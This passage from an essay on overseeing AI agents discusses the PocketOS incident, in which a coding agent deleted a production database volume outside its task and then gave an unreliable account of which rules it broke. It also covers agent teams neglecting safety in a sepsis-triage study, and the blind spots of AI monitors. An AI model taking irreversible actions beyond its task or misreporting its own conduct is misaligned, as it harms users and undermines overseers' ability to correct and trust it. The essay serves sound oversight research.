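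Abdelwahab explained that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command from a program took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to programs' commands and to backups. Abdelwahab also said that Railway had offered narrower tokens, but that its website made the broadest one the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens limited a program to the resources of one team or one project, so a token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

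Crane knew about the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left almost two days to cancel the deletion. The nine seconds the agent took therefore matter less than they seem to. People at Railway had set the commit point when they let programs delete data immediately, and Crane did not know where it was.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". It wrote this after the deletion, so the answer is weak evidence of what led to the command. The answer is also unreliable about which rules the agent broke. The agent does seem to have broken an instruction not to guess, but the other rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting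 a storage volume is not a git command. Railway's record of the command is better evidence because it does not depend on the agent's description.

Similar reports have continued. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described how Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files.

### Setting boundaries before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose that people do much of their overseeing before and after an agent's run, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the researcher's agent, it might include the following:

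| Part of the agenda | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aims come first | Answer routine messages and arrange meetings |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings but may not accept paid work |
| Considerations | Values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | A supervisor owes students time |
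| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask | A message contains a complaint |

The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the researcher reads the record, looks for patterns and revises the agenda for the next run. This is similar to choosing a set-point, except that the agenda contains reasons as well as targets.

Overseers also need a way to make the agent follow the agenda. Baum and colleagues list three: training the agent to respond to it, building restrictions into the agent, and restricting the agent from outside, such as by limiting its network access. PocketOS had written rules for its agent, but no outside restriction prevented the agent from breaking them.

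Actions that break no rule individually but do harm in combination are a harder test. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent declines meetings for good reasons but turns away mostly students. Suppose students request ten meetings in a week and other people request 30. Students tend to ask a day ahead, when 80% of the slots are taken, and the others ask two weeks ahead, when 20% are taken. An agent that declines only when the slot is taken will turn down eight of the students' ten requests and six of the other 30. A researcher who supervises those students would object to the total, even though each refusal is correct.

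An escalation trigger could alert the researcher once the agent has declined three students in a week, but only if someone has thought to count declined students. Counting everything would produce too many false alarms. With 1,000 different counts, each giving a false alarm one week in 20, the researcher would get about 50 a week.

Without a suitable trigger, the researcher discovers the pattern in the record after it has formed. That may be soon enough for the students, because the researcher can offer them other meetings. But in Baum and colleagues' second example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each have a plausible reason to see it, and nobody can take it back. For irreversible actions, a crude cap, such as a rule that the agent must ask before sending any unpublished file to a second person, is safer than a later review. To set such a cap, the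 researcher has to recognise that the action is irreversible, but doesn't have to predict how the harm will build up.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control if nobody uses them properly. Reading the records takes time, and a million machine-written justifications would not count as oversight if no person could read them. They argue that people should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if they cannot make it follow an agenda or cannot inspect what it did. They would also hold the person in charge "answerable" for harm that no reasonable agenda could have foreseen, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. Being answerable means owing an explanation, which is a lighter burden than blame.

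### What evaluators should have to show

*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a well-written agenda is not evidence that oversight works. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 ends in a mistaken deletion that costs $100,000, an average loss of $100 per run. A reviewer who stops 14% of these deletions, about the same share as testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, would reduce the average loss to $86. An undo period that lowers the cost of each deletion to $1,000 would reduce the average loss to $1, even though the agent would make just as many mistakes.

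The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails, so an evaluator has to show that the person understands the situation well enough to take over safely. Error detection requires that errors be detectable, that the overseer be able to recognise them, and that the available interventions work. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so evaluators have to count the harm that people cause by overruling correct outputs.

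The framework also distinguishes people who correct single outputs from those who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and change its design. Someone who checked the correspondence agent's refusals one at a time would approve all of them, and only someone who reviewed the whole week's refusals would notice the students.

### When nobody in a team of agents is responsible

Baum and colleagues leave teams of agents for later work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents share a job that one of them could do alone. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping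 the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents that did a whole job with teams in which a project manager agent divided it among eight coders. All nine members of a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers tried five models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points with two less capable models.

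In a second task, agents built a news recommender from a set of articles in which the most popular were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents' average advantage over teams was 24 points, which fell to 4 after statistical adjustment for the three behaviours.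 The adjustment cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and in the recommender task they explained the gap consistently for only one model.

Any of the nine agents could have run the finished sepsis program, but none was assigned to. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements before dividing the work, and made one coder a safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The lead helped largely through more testing and fixing, while the document seems to have made the agents more cautious. With Opus 4.6, recommender teams using both measures still scored 8 points below a single agent.

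A similar remedy worked in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, where an independent ethics lead closed the gap for Opus 4.1. The study tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the study.

The agent at PocketOS did harm by going outside its assigned task, so a general instruction to stick to that task might have saved the database. The same instruction would probably have made the sepsis programs worse, because the agents there did harm by staying too strictly within their tasks. The safety lead avoids this conflict because only one agent has permission to go beyond its own part of the work.

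### Using AI to watch AI

People cannot read everything that a team of agents writes, so one proposal is to have AI monitors watch the agents. This can work well for single dangerous actions, as it does with the classifier that now approves commands in Claude Code. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had the harder job of noticing when pieces that were acceptable separately were unsafe together, and they did much worse.

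A monitor that only alerts a person would have been too late to prevent the deletion at PocketOS. A monitor with the power to block the command could have prevented it, and would therefore have had functional control over whether the deletion happened. Even a monitor that only sends alerts has functional control over which actions people see. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitor flags 50. A diligent overseer studies all 50 but never sees the other 99,950. If the monitor misses a harmful action, the overseer is in the same position as the warehouse operator with the stuck thermometer.

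Quotations let people check part of a monitor's work. Srinivasan and colleagues told their monitor, a model that read transcripts, to record a behaviour only if it could quote the passage word for word. A person can look up a quotation in seconds, so this rule guards against invented accusations. It does not help people find harmful actions that the monitor missed, because those come with no quotation.

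Someone has to check actions the monitor did not flag to find the harmful ones it missed. If a person checks 300 of them at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level, or about 1,000 actions a day. Random checks therefore find common failures but not rare ones, so the monitor also has to be tested with planted errors, as a human reviewer does.

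A second monitor helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same ones, they still miss 10%. Monitors based on the same model as the agents are more likely to share the agents' blind spots. The monitor and the people checking it also need records that the agents cannot alter, such as Railway's log of the commands it received.

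### Why alignment matters more as control shifts

An overseer who cannot follow an agent's work will accept most of what it proposes. This is safe only so far as the agent's aims match the overseer's, so the case for alignment grows stronger as the agent gains functional control. Suppose the agent settles a share s of all decisions, and its choices are worth αB to the overseer on average, where B is the value of the overseer's own best option and α is the congruence. If the overseer chooses the best option in all other cases, the average loss per decision is

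s(1 − α)B

Raising α from 0.90 to 0.99 saves 0.9% of B per decision if the agent settles 10% of decisions, and 8.9% if it settles 99% of them.

The overseer may be unable to find out what α is. To judge whether a proposal was the best available, they would have to study the alternatives, and if they could do that every time, they would hardly need the agent's judgement. Without that check, a subtly misaligned agent's proposals may look the same to them as a well-aligned agent's.

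Testing agents beforehand only partly solves this problem. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a single agent's good behaviour did not carry over to teams of agents running the same model. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle ready-made ethical cases well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in a noisy situation. An agent could therefore answer every test question about confidentiality correctly and still not recognise a manuscript as confidential when it arrives in a long email thread.

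The objection rules out certainty, but overseers can still gather useful evidence. They can thoroughly study a random sample of decisions to estimate α for ordinary cases, though not for rare disasters. They can also judge some work by its results. A hospital could run the finished sepsis program on the records of past patients and count the missed cases without understanding how the program works.

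Overseers can also prepare for having misjudged an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone does not permanently end human influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. These safeguards can work without anyone verifying the agent's aims beforehand, but people must discover a mismatch while they can still act on it. That depends on independent records and on delays like Railway's 48 hours.

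### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less, or not at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

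Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

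Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei considered such automation clearly desirable in many cases, but thought it might make sense to slow or stop it where it threatened jobs or let AI develop more powerful AI by itself. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

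Amodei's distinction is clear for formal authority, since a parliament that allows driverless ambulances has not given AI the right to make laws. It is less clear for functional control, because much of governing consists of tasks. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system assess every claim from beginning to end, while officials keep the right to change the rules. If the system also writes the reports officials use to learn how the rules are working, they may come to approve whatever changes it recommends, although nobody decided to let AI govern. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Amodei's rivals have the same problem, because a promise to keep people in control protects only formal authority unless it also changes what people can see and stop.

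The distinction is hardest to apply to AI that helps build its successors. Amodei counts writing software as a task, but he also wants people to supervise AI systems that develop new ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. It also reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model.
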